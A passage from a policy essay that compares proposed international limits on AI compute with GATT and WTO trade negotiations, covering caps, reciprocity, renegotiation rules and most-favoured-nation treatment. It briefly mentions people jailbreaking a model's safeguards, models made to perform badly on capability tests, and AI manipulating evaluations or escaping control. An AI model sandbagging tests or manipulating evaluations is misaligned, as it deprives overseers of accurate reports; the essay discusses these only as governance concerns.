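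- Let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, and have independent assessors estimate it.

The group would start with the pause because it is the simplest to enforce, then move to one of the next two options, and introduce the risk ceiling only when assessors are ready for it. GATT began with modest tariff cuts and moved to more ambitious ones, whereas this plan begins with the bluntest restriction and moves to more refined ones. The group also suggests piloting a safety share of roughly 5–20% immediately.

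A risk ceiling would come closest to limiting what people fear, but it relies on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. It would also permit a great deal of risk. If each of three companies ran an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe within 18 months would be about 42%. In its example, the group aims for around 40%, down from 75% without any slowdown.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a simpler plan. Companies would log all their computing work, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. Governments or the companies themselves would then cap the share that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute this way. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly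 improve AI, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

These plans would have governments fix shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan (2026) tests this with an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Among the constant-share rules Gan tries, committing early does little harm unless the safety work also makes models more capable. This exception is large because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean address this by counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

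Other proposals would take effect only after a warning sign. Many AI companies already have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes these policies as conditional red lines. ptd (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, wants companies to commit to using 25% of compute for safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for AI models (*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

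The choice of 205 is rough. It assumes that the damage AI could do doubles with every 5 points, so that at 205 an attack could do as much damage as the Chernobyl disaster ($700 billion), up from $3–6 billion for the worst AI attack so far. But the AI Futures Project estimates that AI may outperform top human experts at almost everything at 210, only 5 points higher. The proposal's main attraction is that companies might accept it now, because it would not restrict them yet.

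Not everyone thinks governments should slow AI at all. IFP, an American think tank that promotes technological progress, considers "pacing" a vague term and warns against lightly giving up the benefits of more advanced AI. It still supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed bans.

### When to relax a cap

Unlike a tariff, which can't usefully go below zero, a compute cap has no natural end point for negotiators to work towards. Most people who propose compute caps expect governments to lift them eventually, but few have explained when.

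*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers this question for a cap signed by China and the NATO countries. None of the nine earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke examined specified how the parties would know its purpose had been achieved. They mostly specify how a state can leave early. The paper then rates seven possible conditions for raising the cap, using "accuracy" to mean how well a condition tracks the real risk.

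| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
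| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety gets the best rating for accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one of Finke's examples, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that made passing the first test the condition for raising the cap would have raised it too early.

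Finke therefore recommends that the cap last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The organisation could only propose the conditions, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw earlier, with four months' notice.

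This allows more time, but it postpones the hardest decision to a moment when a deadlock could be very dangerous. A government that wanted to resume the race would only have to refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide if unanimity seems unlikely. Alternatively, the cap could stay in force until the parties agreed to change it, though fewer governments might then sign.

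### Working in the opposite direction

Trade rounds remove existing restrictions, whereas AI rounds would have to create restrictions, perhaps tighten them, and later relax them. When the Doha Round failed, the tariff bindings of 1994 stayed in force, so members kept their earlier gains. If the first round of AI talks fails, there will be no earlier agreements to remain in force.

Political support for an AI cap would also develop differently from support for tariff cuts. Each tariff cut creates exporters who want further cuts, while the industries that fought it often shrink. An AI cap has few such beneficiaries, and the companies that oppose it keep their chips. The AI Futures Project warns that compute could pile up like "dry tinder" and cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. A sudden collapse would therefore be more dangerous the longer the cap had lasted.

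A long phase-in would defeat the purpose of a cap. Phasing in tariff cuts over eight years gave manufacturers time to adapt to foreign competition, but a similar delay would let AI developers train the models that governments want to prevent. Even a few months' notice might lead them to start large training runs earlier.

Phasing out a cap makes more sense, and Finke envisages raising it in gradual steps. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and doubled every six months would reach 10²⁷ in five years. Governments could stop raising it if something went wrong.

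The pace can also vary. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the delay from capping the share of compute that companies use for research comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when the risks are greater and safety researchers have more capable AI to help them. An agreement based on that idea would start with light limits and tighten them as capabilities rose.

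### Three years of talks and a doubling time of 3.6 months

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model gets right half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

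At that rate, the horizon would almost quadruple during talks as short as the first Geneva round. During talks as long as the Kennedy Round, it would grow by a factor of roughly 1,200, and models could then complete tasks that take a person about 17 years of full-time work. The horizon would grow about a hundredfold between WTO ministerial conferences held two years apart.

Such long extrapolations are unreliable, but the current doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the estimated time horizons were much less certain.

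A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than projected.

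Trade rounds are too slow even if Naam is right. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would still grow eightfold during a three-year negotiation, and governments would be bargaining over limits for models that developers had long since surpassed. The problem is worst before the first agreement, because a cap strict enough to slow progress would give negotiators more time to reach the next one.

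### Ways to keep up

One remedy is to schedule future changes in the first agreement, as governments did with the eight-year tariff cuts. A compute cap that fell by a fixed percentage each year would make later rounds of talks unnecessary. But governments could accept such a formula in principle and still fail to agree on the numbers, as they did in the Doha Round.

The choice of formula would be contentious. Suppose the largest training run in one state uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest in its rival uses 5 × 10²⁵, a quarter as much. A 50% linear cut would still leave the first state with four times as much as the second. The Swiss formula, with A set at 5 × 10²⁵, would limit the first state to 4 × 10²⁵ and the second to 2.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 1.6. The leader would therefore prefer the linear cut, while its rival would prefer the Swiss formula.

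A formula could instead depend on measured capabilities, like the trigger at 205 points, so that it responds to how fast AI improves. Companies might make their models do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the relevant tasks and reviewing the companies' research. Auditors would need far more access than most companies have given outsiders so far.

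Governments could also let a technical body change the limits, but this would be faster only if the body could decide by itself. Finke's new organisation could supply expertise, but every signatory would still have to accept its proposals. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, contains a useful compromise. If its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them. The United States and China would be reluctant to accept such votes on AI, though they might if the treaty restricted how far the limits could move in a year.

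The Montreal Protocol grew out of a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research and cooperation but set no binding limits on emissions until the protocol added them two years later. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for that order, and would impose the cap at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing it until later. This is a sensible response to the speed of AI, but it gives up much of what makes a framework treaty easy to sign, because governments would have to accept the cap when they joined, whereas they could join the Vienna Convention before agreeing to any binding limits.

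## Reciprocity and the balance of concessions

Governments will accept a formula for cutting tariffs or compute only if they think it treats them fairly. Trade negotiators judge fairness by reciprocity, which in GATT means that a country should gain about as much in new exports as it allows in new imports.

### How negotiators count concessions

In the early GATT rounds, a country could normally ask for a tariff cut only on products of which it was the principal supplier, alone or with others. Suppose country B supplies 70% of the wine that A imports and C supplies 5%. A has to give every member the same tariff, so if it bargained with C, most of the benefit would go to B, which had offered nothing. A therefore bargains with B, which has the most to gain and can offer the most in return. The WTO's *Article XXVIII*, a commentary on that part of the treaty, notes that C could still make a request,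 but A could refuse if B wasn't taking part in the talks.

The principal supplier usually received an initial negotiating right, like the one Canada holds on Timor-Leste's honey. When governments switched to formulas in the Kennedy Round, most tariff cuts no longer had an initial negotiator. Members agreed that the right would "float", meaning it belongs to whichever country is the principal supplier when a dispute over the tariff comes up.

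Negotiators then have to add up what each side has offered, and the result depends on how they measure it. Suppose A offers to cut a tariff from 20% to 10% on $200 million of annual imports, and B offers to cut one from 30% to 10% on $100 million. If they count only the trade covered, A has offered twice as much as B. If they multiply the trade by the size of the cut, each has offered $20 million in lost duties. But if each percentage point off the tariff raises A's imports by 1% and B's by 2%, A will import $20 million more and B $40 million more, so A has offered half as much as B.

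Predicted imports come closest to what exporters care about, but they require a forecast. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round did try to balance the expected growth of imports and exports, according to a history cited in *Reciprocity and the Labor Market Effects of Trade Liberalization* (Bown, Caliendo and colleagues, 2025).

### Equal changes and equal levels

Under GATT reciprocity, countries exchange comparable changes in openness and need not end up with equal tariffs. If country A charges 4% on cars and country B charges 12%, they might agree to cut to 2% and 9%, as long as each expects its imports and exports to grow by similar amounts. President Trump's "reciprocal tariffs" policy instead matches tariff levels product by product and country by country, as Bown and colleagues explain. B would have to cut its tariff to 4%, or A would raise its own to 12%.

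Comparing only tariff levels ignores the concessions B may have made to keep its 12% tariff, such as deep cuts on other products, even though equal levels sound fairer. Equal changes in trade don't require equal tariff cuts. Bown and colleagues show that a larger country reciprocates with a smaller change in its tariffs, because a cut of one percentage point brings far more goods into a huge market than into a small one.

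### Why the terms of trade stay the same

Bagwell and Staiger formally defined the reciprocity that negotiators already practiced. Tariff changes are reciprocal if they raise the value of each country's imports by as much as the value of its exports, measured at world prices from before the agreement.

Suppose A exports wheat and imports bicycles. M is the number of bicycles it imports, E is the tonnes of wheat it exports, and p is the world price of a bicycle in tonnes of wheat. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the agreement. If A pays for all its imports with exports, then:

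p₀M₀ = E₀ and p₁M₁ = E₁

Reciprocity adds a third condition:

p₀(M₁ − M₀) = E₁ − E₀

Adding p₀M₀ = E₀ to this gives p₀M₁ = E₁. Since p₁M₁ also equals E₁, p₁ must equal p₀, so the world price hasn't changed.

For example, A might start by buying 100 bicycles with 200 tonnes of wheat, or 2 tonnes each. Under a reciprocal agreement, it might buy 150 bicycles with 300 tonnes, still 2 tonnes each. If A had cut its tariff alone, it might have had to export 300 tonnes for only 120 bicycles, or 2.5 tonnes each.

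A government that expects a reciprocal deal therefore doesn't have to worry that world prices will move against it, and can judge the deal by its effects at home. Bown and colleagues extend this to jobs. In their basic model, a country can use its own tariff cuts alone to predict how many workers will have to change industries. Real countries run trade deficits and surpluses. The researchers find that reciprocal cuts still leave world prices unchanged if those imbalances stay the same, but the formula for a reciprocal cut is different.

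Actual agreements can miss this standard by a wide margin. The United States has accused China, which joined the WTO in 2001, of failing to reciprocate. But Bown and colleagues calculate that China cut its tariffs by more than it needed to match the cuts other members were making at the time. The extra cuts raised Americans' real incomes by improving the United States' terms of trade, and also caused about as many American workers to change jobs as the United States' own cuts did. An exchange can therefore benefit a country overall and still cause resentment there. It's also unclear what cuts a new member should match, since existing members had already been cutting tariffs for decades.

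### What the bargaining records show

Reciprocal bargaining is older than GATT. Naidu (2025), in *WTO Reform*, traces it to a 1934 American law, under which the United States had made separate agreements with 27 countries by 1945. GATT's main innovation was to let governments balance what they gave and gained across the whole group, instead of with each country separately. Suppose new tariff cuts lead A to buy $10 million more from B, B to buy $10 million more from C, and C to buy $10 million more from A. No pair of countries is in balance, but each country's exports rise as much as its imports.

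In *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2020) examined declassified records of GATT's Torquay Round of 1950–51, which list offers and counteroffers for individual products. They found surprisingly little strategic behaviour, and signs that governments considered the balance of concessions across all their bargains, not just with each partner. They also offer evidence that relaxing the demand for balance between each pair of countries was important to GATT's success.

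A later model by Bagwell and Staiger, in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies*, helps to explain the lack of bluffing. In the model, three countries must treat each other equally and keep their overall trade in balance. Bagwell and Staiger identify outcomes that the countries can reach when each makes the proposal that is best for it whatever the others propose. The countries make their proposals and then rebalance them, which is roughly what happened at Torquay.

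Torquay was a single round and its results were modest, so the records can't show how governments behave when the stakes are much higher. Two AI powers negotiating alone would also have no third country through which to balance an unequal exchange. Bringing in states that make chips or chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, would give the two powers more to trade with.

### Taking back a promise

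GATT's members can also withdraw a promise without leaving the treaty. Article XXVIII sets out the procedure. Suppose Timor-Leste wants to raise its ceiling on honey from 40% to 60%:

1. It notifies the other members three to six months before the end of a three-year period.
2. It negotiates with Canada, which holds the initial negotiating right, and with the principal supplier if that is another country. It also consults members with a "substantial interest", which in practice has meant about 10% of the market.
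3. It can offer compensation, such as a lower ceiling on maple syrup.
4. If they can't agree, it can raise the honey ceiling anyway. The other countries then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent" concessions, with 30 days' notice.

If Canada expects to lose $100,000 a year in honey sales, it can withdraw concessions worth about $100,000 to Timor-Leste, but not $1 million. A government that can't wait until the period ends needs the other members' permission, unless it had already reserved the right to renegotiate. If it reserves that right, its partners may also reopen the concessions they negotiated with it.

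Small exporters can have a lot at stake even if they sell little of the product. The Uruguay Round therefore gave the right to take part in these negotiations to the member that depends most on the affected sales, measured as a share of its total exports. Argentina had made a similar argument in 1992, when the European Community was renegotiating its concessions on soybeans, and the Community eventually recognised Argentina's claim.

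The hardest step is deciding what is equivalent. For a product with no quota, members look mainly at past trade. If a country replaces an unlimited concession with a quota, the rules add an allowance for growth of at least 10%. For a new product, with less than three years of statistics, members also consider production capacity, investment and forecasts of demand. An AI agreement would need something like the rule for new products. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would grow almost sixteenfold during one of GATT's three-year periods.

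### Two AI powers with 75 and 15 units of compute

Suppose country A has 75 units of compute, country B has 15, and other countries have the remaining 10. The table shows three ways for A and B to cut back.

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A gives up | B gives up | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 75 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% cut | 37.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Equal cut of 10 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
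| Common cap of 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The equal cut looks most like GATT's rule of equal changes, but B would be foolish to accept it, because B would lose two-thirds of its compute while A would lose 13% and increase its relative lead. The common cap requires equal final levels, like Trump's version of reciprocity, and A would object that it was doing all the cutting.

The 50% cut keeps the ratio at 5 to 1, just as a reciprocal trade deal keeps world prices constant. It is the most natural starting point for talks because neither side's relative position changes. But A would complain that it was giving up five times as many units as B, and B would be signing a treaty that kept it in second place.

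Trade negotiators can settle such arguments more easily because they have a common measure. When A buys another $10 million of goods from B, the same $10 million shows up as B's exports. Compute has a market price too, since companies rent it by the hour, but that price measures only what A loses by switching off its chips, not how much safer B becomes.

The ratio may also be the wrong thing to balance. If a dangerous training run required 10 units, A could still carry it out after either the 50% cut or the equal cut, but B could not. Under the common cap of 15, both could. A cap of 5 would stop both, and would require A to give up 70 units and B to give up 10.

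A might even prefer no agreement. Bagwell and Staiger (2016), in *The Design of Trade Agreements*, note that when two countries are very unequal, the larger one may do better in a tariff war than under free trade. Something similar could be true of an AI race. If winning is worth 20, losing is worth -40 and mutual restraint is worth 0, as in the first AI table above, A will prefer to race once it thinks its chance of winning is more than two in three. A lead of 5 to 1 might well persuade it that its chance is that high. An agreement would then require B to offer something besides its own restraint, or A to become more worried about a catastrophe.

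Countries could avoid haggling over units by agreeing on when to slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations. Developers would have to slow or pause specified work when these signs appeared. The same rule would apply to both countries, but the leader would probably reach a warning sign first and so have to slow down first. The leader would still keep its chips, which might make the rule easier to accept than a common cap.

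Copying Article XXVIII would be risky. Suppose that after the 50% cut, A wants 10 more units. If B may also add 10, it goes from 7.5 to 17.5, and the ratio of A's compute to B's falls from 5 to about 2.7. If B may add only the same percentage as A, it gets 2 more units and the ratio stays at 5. Either rule is defensible, but the first raises the two powers' combined total from 45 units to 65 and the second raises it to 57, and both increase the danger to everyone else. An AI agreement should therefore push A towards compensation that doesn't add compute, such as accepting more inspections, and allow matching increases only up to a joint ceiling.

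### How the example compares with current estimates

The split of 75 and 15 is close to one published by the bank MUFG. Its newsletter *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the United States' share of frontier AI compute at about 75% and China's at 15%, and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

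Newer estimates are more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts that share at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models.

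If the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, a 50% cut would leave them with 36 and 5. A cut of 10 units each would leave the United States with 62 and China with none. A common cap at China's level would require the United States to give up 62 units. Small errors in the estimate of China's compute would therefore greatly change the effect of each rule.

The figures also depend on how compute is attributed to each country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, against more than 70% for five American companies. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and starts from a gap of about 6 to 1. Some chips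 could count for either side because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Each government would argue for the count that suited it. Under a percentage cut, a government gains by hiding chips. If B has 15 units but declares only 10, it gives up 5 under a 50% cut and keeps 10, instead of the 7.5 it would keep if it declared all 15. A could also pad its declaration with old chips it was about to scrap anyway.

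The timing would be contentious too. In Rhodium Group's scenario of a more transactional American policy, the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. With strict controls, it reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. A government that expects the balance to shift in its favor has a reason to delay, and each side can currently find a forecast that supports waiting.

### Trading chips for inspections

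If the two sides can't agree on a fair exchange of compute for compute, they could exchange different things. Tariff negotiators have long traded cuts on one good for cuts on another, such as wheat for bicycles. The United States has a great deal of compute and wants to know what Chinese developers are doing, while China is short of chips and could open its data centres to inspectors.

The two governments have already made at least one exchange of this kind. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of key materials. China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But both sides were trading physical goods, and each government could see within weeks whether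 the other was delivering.

Chip access would be a large concession. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow up to a million of them. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at about the same speed. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. A million H200s would therefore be about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. In the example, that would raise B from 15 units to 20. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

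Americans disagree about whether to offer this. Rhodium Group describes one camp, including Anthropic, that thinks the United States has limited time to use its lead and can safely slow down only if China does too. The other camp, associated with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, while selling to China keeps it dependent. Both camps could want inspections, since neither can otherwise be sure what China does with its compute.

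China also has reasons to hesitate. It wants more computing power, but it has been willing to forgo American chips to build up its own industry, so it values access less than its shortage suggests. Inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets. As Wagman points out, neither government has reason to hold back unless it is confident that the other is doing the same. China would therefore want inspectors in American data centres as well, and the two sides would have to settle whether equal access meant the same number of visits or the same share of sites. If it meant the same share, the United States could host five times as many visits, because it has five times as much compute.

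Another problem is that the United States can't take back a chip after delivery, whereas China can send inspectors home at any time. Renting out compute instead would solve this for Washington, because an American cloud company could see who was using its chips and cut them off. The government could also make inspections a condition of the licences that its November 2026 export rule requires for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. But Washington could end such an arrangement whenever it liked, and Beijing is trying to escape that kind of dependence.

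Instalments would be easier for both sides to accept. The United States could send a million chips in ten shipments of 100,000, each after a successful round of inspections. If China stopped the inspections after the first shipment, it would have gained only half a unit of compute, and if the United States stopped the shipments, China would have revealed the results of only one round. The two sides would not have to agree on how many chips an inspection is worth, as long as each preferred what it was getting to what it was giving. The agreement should still specify in advance what each side may withhold if the other withdraws a concession. For example, a refused inspection could suspend the next shipment. Without a common measure, the two sides would be unlikely to agree on what was "substantially equivalent" in the middle of a dispute.

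## Most-favoured-nation treatment and free riding

If the United States sold China more chips in return for inspections, India or Brazil might ask for the same chips on the same terms. In trade they would have a right to equal terms, because under Article I of GATT a member that gives one country a tariff advantage must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to every other member (WTO, 2026).

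### How a tariff cut reaches a third country

Suppose country A imports $60 million of bicycles a year from B and $40 million from C, and charges a 20% tariff on both. B offers to lower its wheat tariff if A halves its bicycle tariff, and A agrees. Article I then obliges A to charge 10% on C's bicycles too. Even if imports don't grow, the duty on B's bicycles falls by $6 million a year and the duty on C's by $4 million. If C exports wheat, it also benefits from B's lower wheat tariff. C is a free rider because it has given nothing in return for these benefits.

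Under an older version of the clause, conditional MFN treatment, C gets the 10% rate only if it offers A an equivalent concession. The United States followed this version from its 1778 treaty with France until 1923. *Do countries free ride on MFN?* (Ludema and Mayda, 2009) quotes John Jay, who ran American foreign affairs in 1787 and thought it unjust that the Dutch should get "without any price at all" a privilege for which France had given a great deal.

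Conditional treatment was hard to run because governments had to agree on what counted as an equivalent concession for every new deal. American negotiators in the 1940s also wanted to end the lower tariffs that Britain and its empire gave each other. They got an unconditional clause into the GATT, but had to let some existing preferences continue.

The clause protects B as well as C. Without it, A could accept B's wheat concession and then grant C a 5% bicycle tariff a year later. B's manufacturers, still paying 10%, would lose the sales that B had bargained for. Under Article I, B gets the 5% rate automatically. The clause also helps countries with little to bargain with. According to UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update* (2026), the least developed countries together account for about 1.1% of world exports, which is why few governments would go out of their way to bargain with them.

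GATT has always allowed exceptions to MFN treatment. Members can form free trade areas if they remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them, and richer countries can charge developing countries lower tariffs. The WTO estimates that the share of world goods trade on MFN terms fell from about 80% to 72% by the end of February 2026, mainly because of new tariffs aimed at particular countries. This share doesn't measure how far tariffs are from MFN rates. It didn't change when the United States and China steeply cut their tariffs on each other in May 2025, because the lower tariffs still weren't MFN rates.

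### Evidence on free riding

Ludema and Mayda's model shows how free riding would affect tariffs. Leaving domestic politics and free trade areas aside, negotiators arrive at:

Tariff = (1 − Θ) / ε

Θ is the share of imports that comes from countries taking part in the talks, and ε is again the elasticity of foreign export supply. If ε is 1, a government that bargains with nobody sets a tariff of 100%. If it bargains with the suppliers of 60% of its imports, it sets a tariff of 40%, because the negotiators ignore the benefit of a lower tariff to the other suppliers. If all its suppliers take part, the tariff falls to zero.

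Large exporters have much more reason to take part than small ones. An exporter with 40% of the market gets 40% of the benefit of a tariff cut, and its participation also makes the cut much larger. An exporter with 4% gets a tenth as much from the same cut and has about a tenth as much effect on the cut's size, so its incentive to join is about a hundredth as strong. The model therefore predicts lower tariffs on products that come from a few large suppliers. It also offers an explanation for why GATT members tended to bargain with the principal supplier.

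Nobody has full records of who negotiated each tariff, so Ludema and Mayda used the concentration of suppliers as a proxy, measured by adding up the squares of their market shares. Two suppliers with half the market each score 0.5, and ten with a tenth each score 0.1. American tariffs after the Tokyo and Uruguay Rounds were lower where suppliers were more concentrated, as the model predicted.

Ludema and Mayda (2013), in *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?*, found the same pattern across more than 30 WTO members. In an earlier draft, Ludema and Mayda (2010), a rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with a tariff 0.8 percentage points lower for products where the importer had market power. The average tariff was 13%. The predicted cuts were largest for machinery and transport equipment and smallest for food, textiles and clothing.

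The 2013 paper estimates that WTO negotiations lowered the average tariff by 22% to 27% compared with what governments would have charged without cooperating. A reduction of that size would bring a 20% tariff down to about 15%. The talks achieved this despite free riding, and the estimate doesn't measure how much further tariffs would have fallen without it.

Bagwell and Staiger doubt that free riding matters much. Since reciprocal tariff cuts leave world prices unchanged, C's manufacturers would gain nothing from a reciprocal deal between A and B. Bagwell and Staiger also found no sign of free riding in the tariffs of countries that had recently joined the WTO. Ludema and Mayda reply that exact reciprocity takes more information than negotiators have. They cite a survey of delegations to the Uruguay Round, none of which had tried to calculate the concessions it received from others. They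 also find that free riding has weak effects in many developing countries. This fits the results for new members, since free riders gain little from tariff cuts by a country with little market power. Free riding probably keeps some tariffs higher than they would otherwise be, but it hasn't stopped governments from cutting tariffs.

### Ways around the rule

One old way around most-favoured-nation treatment was to define a product so narrowly that only one country could supply it. In 1904 Germany lowered its tariff on large dappled mountain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for at least a month each year above 800 metres. Switzerland had plenty of these cattle, unlike most of Germany's other suppliers. International product codes now make this harder.

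In the Tokyo Round, governments that were worried about free riders wrote several codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards that applied only to the members that signed them. The Uruguay Round later turned most of these codes into agreements that bound all members, but the agreement on government procurement still applies only to its signatories. Each signatory opens some of its public contracts to companies from the others, and companies from countries that stay out have no right to bid. In a March 2026 paper to the WTO, the United States calls this a closed plurilateral agreement and argues that it gives outsiders a reason to join.

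The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of 1996 took the opposite approach. Its members abolished their tariffs on computers, semiconductors and related products for every WTO member, including those that hadn't signed. They agreed to start only when participants covered approximately 90% of world trade in the products. According to a presentation to a workshop of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, this condition was meant to limit free riding.

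When ministers announced the agreement in December 1996, the 28 signatories accounted for 83.4% of the trade, according to SUNS (1997), a trade news bulletin. Ten more countries had agreed to join by March. The declaration also let participants go ahead if they ended up "somewhat short" of 90%, so that a minor exporter couldn't hold up the agreement. They didn't need this option, since a minister told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1997), that the agreement covered 93% of a trade worth nearly $600 billion and that the first cuts had taken effect on 1 July. Outsiders, with the remaining 7%, seem to have got free access for up to about $40 billion of exports. Many of them joined later anyway. *Information Technology*, a page from the US Trade Representative (USTR), reports 82 participants with 97% of the trade.

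The ITA's members didn't need other countries' permission because each was only lowering its own tariffs, but adding a new plurilateral agreement to the WTO's rules requires consensus. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) reports that 131 members, 79% of the total, now support an agreement on making investment easier. They have proposed adding it 12 times, and each time at least one member, usually India, has refused.

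### The American case against equal treatment

The United States argues that unconditional MFN treatment is out of date. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) told the WTO that the principle dated from a time when governments expected their economies to become more alike. Under MFN, two WTO members that want to lower tariffs for each other must lower them for all members, unless an exception applies. USTR says that as a result they usually don't lower them at all.

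The March 2026 paper adds that MFN treatment has never been as universal as its defenders suggest, citing the exceptions, the Tokyo Round codes and the United States' own conditional treaties. It suggests making MFN status depend on factors such as a country's openness, transparency and commitment to fair competition. To get around the block on plurilateral agreements, it proposes that willing members run an agreement among themselves for a trial period, such as five years. The agreement would become part of the WTO's rules if those members then accounted for an agreed percentage of the trade.

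US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer made the argument more bluntly at a G20 meeting in October, complaining that MFN treatment would require the United States to treat the United Kingdom and China the same (IANS, *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO*, 2026). The European Union shares part of this view and has proposed sectoral agreements whose benefits would go only to participants (Kanth, *WTO*, 2026).

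Most members that have spoken up defend the principle. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, told the same G20 meeting that it guarantees the smallest trader the same terms as the largest. Webindia123's *India cannot support making MFN conditional* (2026) records Goyal's objection to conditions "chosen by some WTO members". China's ambassador to the WTO said that governments can't apply the principle only when it suits them. Xinhua's *中方关于世贸组织改革须坚持最惠国待遇原则等主张得到广泛支持* (2026), a state media report, lists the African Group, India, Pakistan and Indonesia among those that agreed. Naidu's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) notes that Britain wants to keep MFN treatment as a core principle but recognises the pressure to revisit it.

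The two sides also disagree about how much of the old system is left. China cites the 72% figure as evidence that the system still works. The United States called the figure "myopic" at a meeting in October 2025, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group, and the WTO's Director-General strongly objected.

The United States is right that a country with low tariffs has little left to offer, and little to withhold, when it has to treat everyone alike. But the complaint that MFN bargaining produces nothing is true of the Doha Round and not of the eight rounds before it. The American papers also present the United States as an open economy that others exploit, although by the end of February 2026 its average tariff had risen by 11 percentage points, to 13.5%, in little over a year. Conditional treatment would also revive the old disputes about what counts as equivalent. The WTO's 166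 members form 13,695 pairs, and each pair could argue about whether one of them was open enough.

A formal change to the rule looks distant. Greer didn't propose a joint statement at the G20 and expects consensus to take time. Trade β Blog reports that the WTO's reform talks are meant to produce some kind of outcome in 2028. Meanwhile, governments that dislike the rule can keep departing from it.

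### Why equal treatment adds little to a training limit

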